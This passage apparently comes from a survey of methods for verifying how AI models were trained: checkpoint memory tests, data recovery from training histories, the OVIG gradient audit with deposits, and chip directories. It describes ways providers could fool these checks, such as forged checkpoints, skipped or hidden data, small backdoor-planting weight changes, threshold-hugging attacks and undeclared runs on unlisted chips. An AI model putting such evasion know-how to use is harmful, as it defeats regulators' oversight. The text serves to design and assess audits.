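Since a verifier can afford to re-execute only a few segments, Choi and colleagues looked in 2023 for a test cheap enough to run on all of them. They relied on the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. For an item d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen items − loss on d

where the loss is the model's error. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, M was highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the item, and then it slowly declined. When they replaced the later checkpoints with invented ones that blended smoothly into a final model, the peaks were missing, although the model's overall error looked normal. Testing one per cent of the data in each segment was enough to see this, and their new tests cost 1.3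 per cent as much as the training run.

The same effect limits how much declared data a provider can secretly skip. Suppose the verifier draws a line so that, for a tenth of all unseen items, the rise in M over the segment falls below it. Let v be this share, f the (smaller) share of genuinely used items below the line, and κ the fraction of declared items that the provider skipped. Skipped items behave like unseen ones, so the share of declared items below the line is

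f′ = (1 − κ)·f + κ·v ≥ κ·v

and κ can be at most f′/v. If 4 per cent of the declared items fall below the line, compared with 10 per cent of unseen ones, the provider skipped at most 40 per cent. In tests that skipped between none and 95 per cent of a segment, the bound came close to the true figure. The verifier can then re-execute the segments with high values.

Secretly added data is usually the greater worry for a regulator, and the memory test cannot find it because the verifier does not know which items to test. Choi and colleagues instead look for segments in which the weights moved unusually far. This exposed a segment with 50 per cent more text of the same kind, and one with 5 per cent of computer code added to ordinary web text. They acknowledge that this method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, or small changes to the weights that plant a backdoor. A provider might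 also hide extra data by briefly using a lower learning rate than it reports, but they did not test this.

Their verifier sees the training data, which many providers would refuse to show. Chang and colleagues try to manage with the checkpoints and the training program alone. They argue that an honest history contains more information about its data than a forged one, because a forger's checkpoints depend partly on the final model it wants to reach. The verifier therefore tries to recover usable training data from the history:

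1. It starts with a small set of artificial images.
2. It picks a stretch of the history, starts from the first checkpoint in the stretch, and trains on the artificial images.
3. It adjusts the images so that the training ends closer to the last checkpoint in the stretch, and repeats this for 300 rounds.
4. It trains three new networks on the finished images and measures their accuracy on real test images.

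The claimant whose history gives the highest accuracy wins. Chang and colleagues tested three image classifiers on two data sets and compared each honest history with seven forged ones. With the largest artificial sets, of 500 or 1,000 images, the honest history won in all six combinations of classifier and data set, with 1.07 to 1.41 times the accuracy of the best forgery. Smaller sets were unreliable. On CIFAR-10, the simpler data set, the best forgery beat the honest history in every test with 10 or 100 images, and in one case scored nearly twice as high.

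The method is better suited to ownership disputes than to regulation, because it ranks rival claims to one model, and a provider's transcript normally has no honest rival to compare it with. It also assumes that a forger uses less computation than honest training requires. A provider that trained on forbidden data really did the training, so its history should contain plenty of information about its data. The test might still expose a run whose data were completely different from those declared, but a small forbidden portion would probably lower the score very little. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the method works on large language models.

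### Auditing a committed run

*OVIG* also uses re-execution, but it compares gradients. Before training starts, the model's owner publishes the initial model, the data and their order, the settings, the random seeds and the limits for the later check. After the provider has committed to its checkpoints, each committee member re-executes the chosen segments. It then computes the gradient on one batch of data twice, once with its own final weights and once with the provider's.

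The committee sorts the differences between the two gradients for all the weights by size and compares them with a limit at many points in the ranking, from the smallest to the largest. A single total distance could hide a change confined to a few weights. The limits come from honest runs on ten types of GPU, multiplied by three as a safety margin. Without this margin, the check rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps. With the margin, it rejected up to 1.1 per cent of honest segments when the limits came from a different data set.

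The check caught every attempt to drop a tenth of each batch, reuse old gradients, compute at lower precision or alter the inputs. A harder test used an attacker that knew the limits and pushed each update as far as it could without exceeding them. The attacker tried to change 100 answers that the model had got right by the narrowest margins. For comparison, the same attacker also faced a distance threshold like the one in proof-of-learning:

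| Model | Distance threshold, segments of 1 step | Distance threshold, segments of 2,000 steps | *OVIG*, both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text) | 2% changed | 11% changed | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 0% changed | 100% changed | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 60% changed | 100% changed | 0% |

Under a memory test based on the work of Choi and colleagues, the attacker changed 86 per cent of the answers on Qwen3-4B, as many as with no check. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' warning about small changes to the weights. *OVIG* tested its own versions of these rival checks, not the complete systems.

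Long segments make the system practical. For a projected run of a million steps that trains 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, segments of 2,000 steps reduce the stored evidence from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes (units slightly larger than terabytes and gigabytes). If five committee members each rerun 5 per cent of the segments, total computation rises by 14.3 per cent.

The zeros in the table apply only to segments that the committee opens, which are 25 of the 500 in the projected run. If the provider cheats in 50 of the 500, the chance of exposure is about 93 per cent, but it falls to 5 per cent if the provider cheats in only one. Cheating in one segment may be enough to change a chosen answer. In another of *OVIG*'s experiments, with no check on the updates, each of ten altered stretches of 100 steps changed the answer it was meant to change, while the image model's overall accuracy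 fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent.

*OVIG* tries to deter cheating by making the provider pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. If an audit has a 5 per cent chance of detecting cheating and a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the formula adds about $21 to the required deposit for every dollar the provider could gain from undetected cheating. This may work for a commercial fine-tuning job, but it is unlikely to work for a state.

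The system also makes the data public and offers no privacy during an audit. For secret models, Shavit proposes a cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The provider first hands over only hashes of its transcript. It later loads the matching files into the cluster, which reruns segments of the training, checks the data against the rules and reports only the results. Shavit expects that keeping the cluster compatible with the provider's own hardware may be difficult.

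### Chips the verifier does not know of

A perfect audit of a declared run shows how the provider made that model, but not what else the provider trained. If every chip has a recorder, an undeclared run on those chips produces snapshots that the provider cannot explain. A run on chips missing from the verifier's list produces no snapshots, and it need not use many chips. By Shavit's figures, 314 H100s working at full speed could complete a run of about 10²⁵ operations in a year. Those chips would be about 0.3 per cent of a stock of 100,000.

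Shavit proposes a directory of every chip and its owner, starting at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, the sizes used for efficient training hardware. Governments would count the chips there and track them through cutting, packaging and sale, and whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. If many of one owner's chips were reported lost or destroyed, the verifier could investigate.

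The directory would not cover chips sold before it existed. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that weight logging needs, and governments may be unable to find them all. Consumer graphics cards also provide computing power, though they are less efficient for large runs because they exchange data more slowly. A verifier therefore cannot expect to detect training runs small enough to be done on these older chips and graphics cards.

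A model trained on hidden chips may be discovered if the provider later continues its training on monitored ones, because the provider must then explain where the starting weights came from. The provider can avoid having to explain this by keeping the model on unmonitored hardware. Shavit notes that people can copy finished weights without detection and run them on consumer graphics cards, where no recorder will read them.
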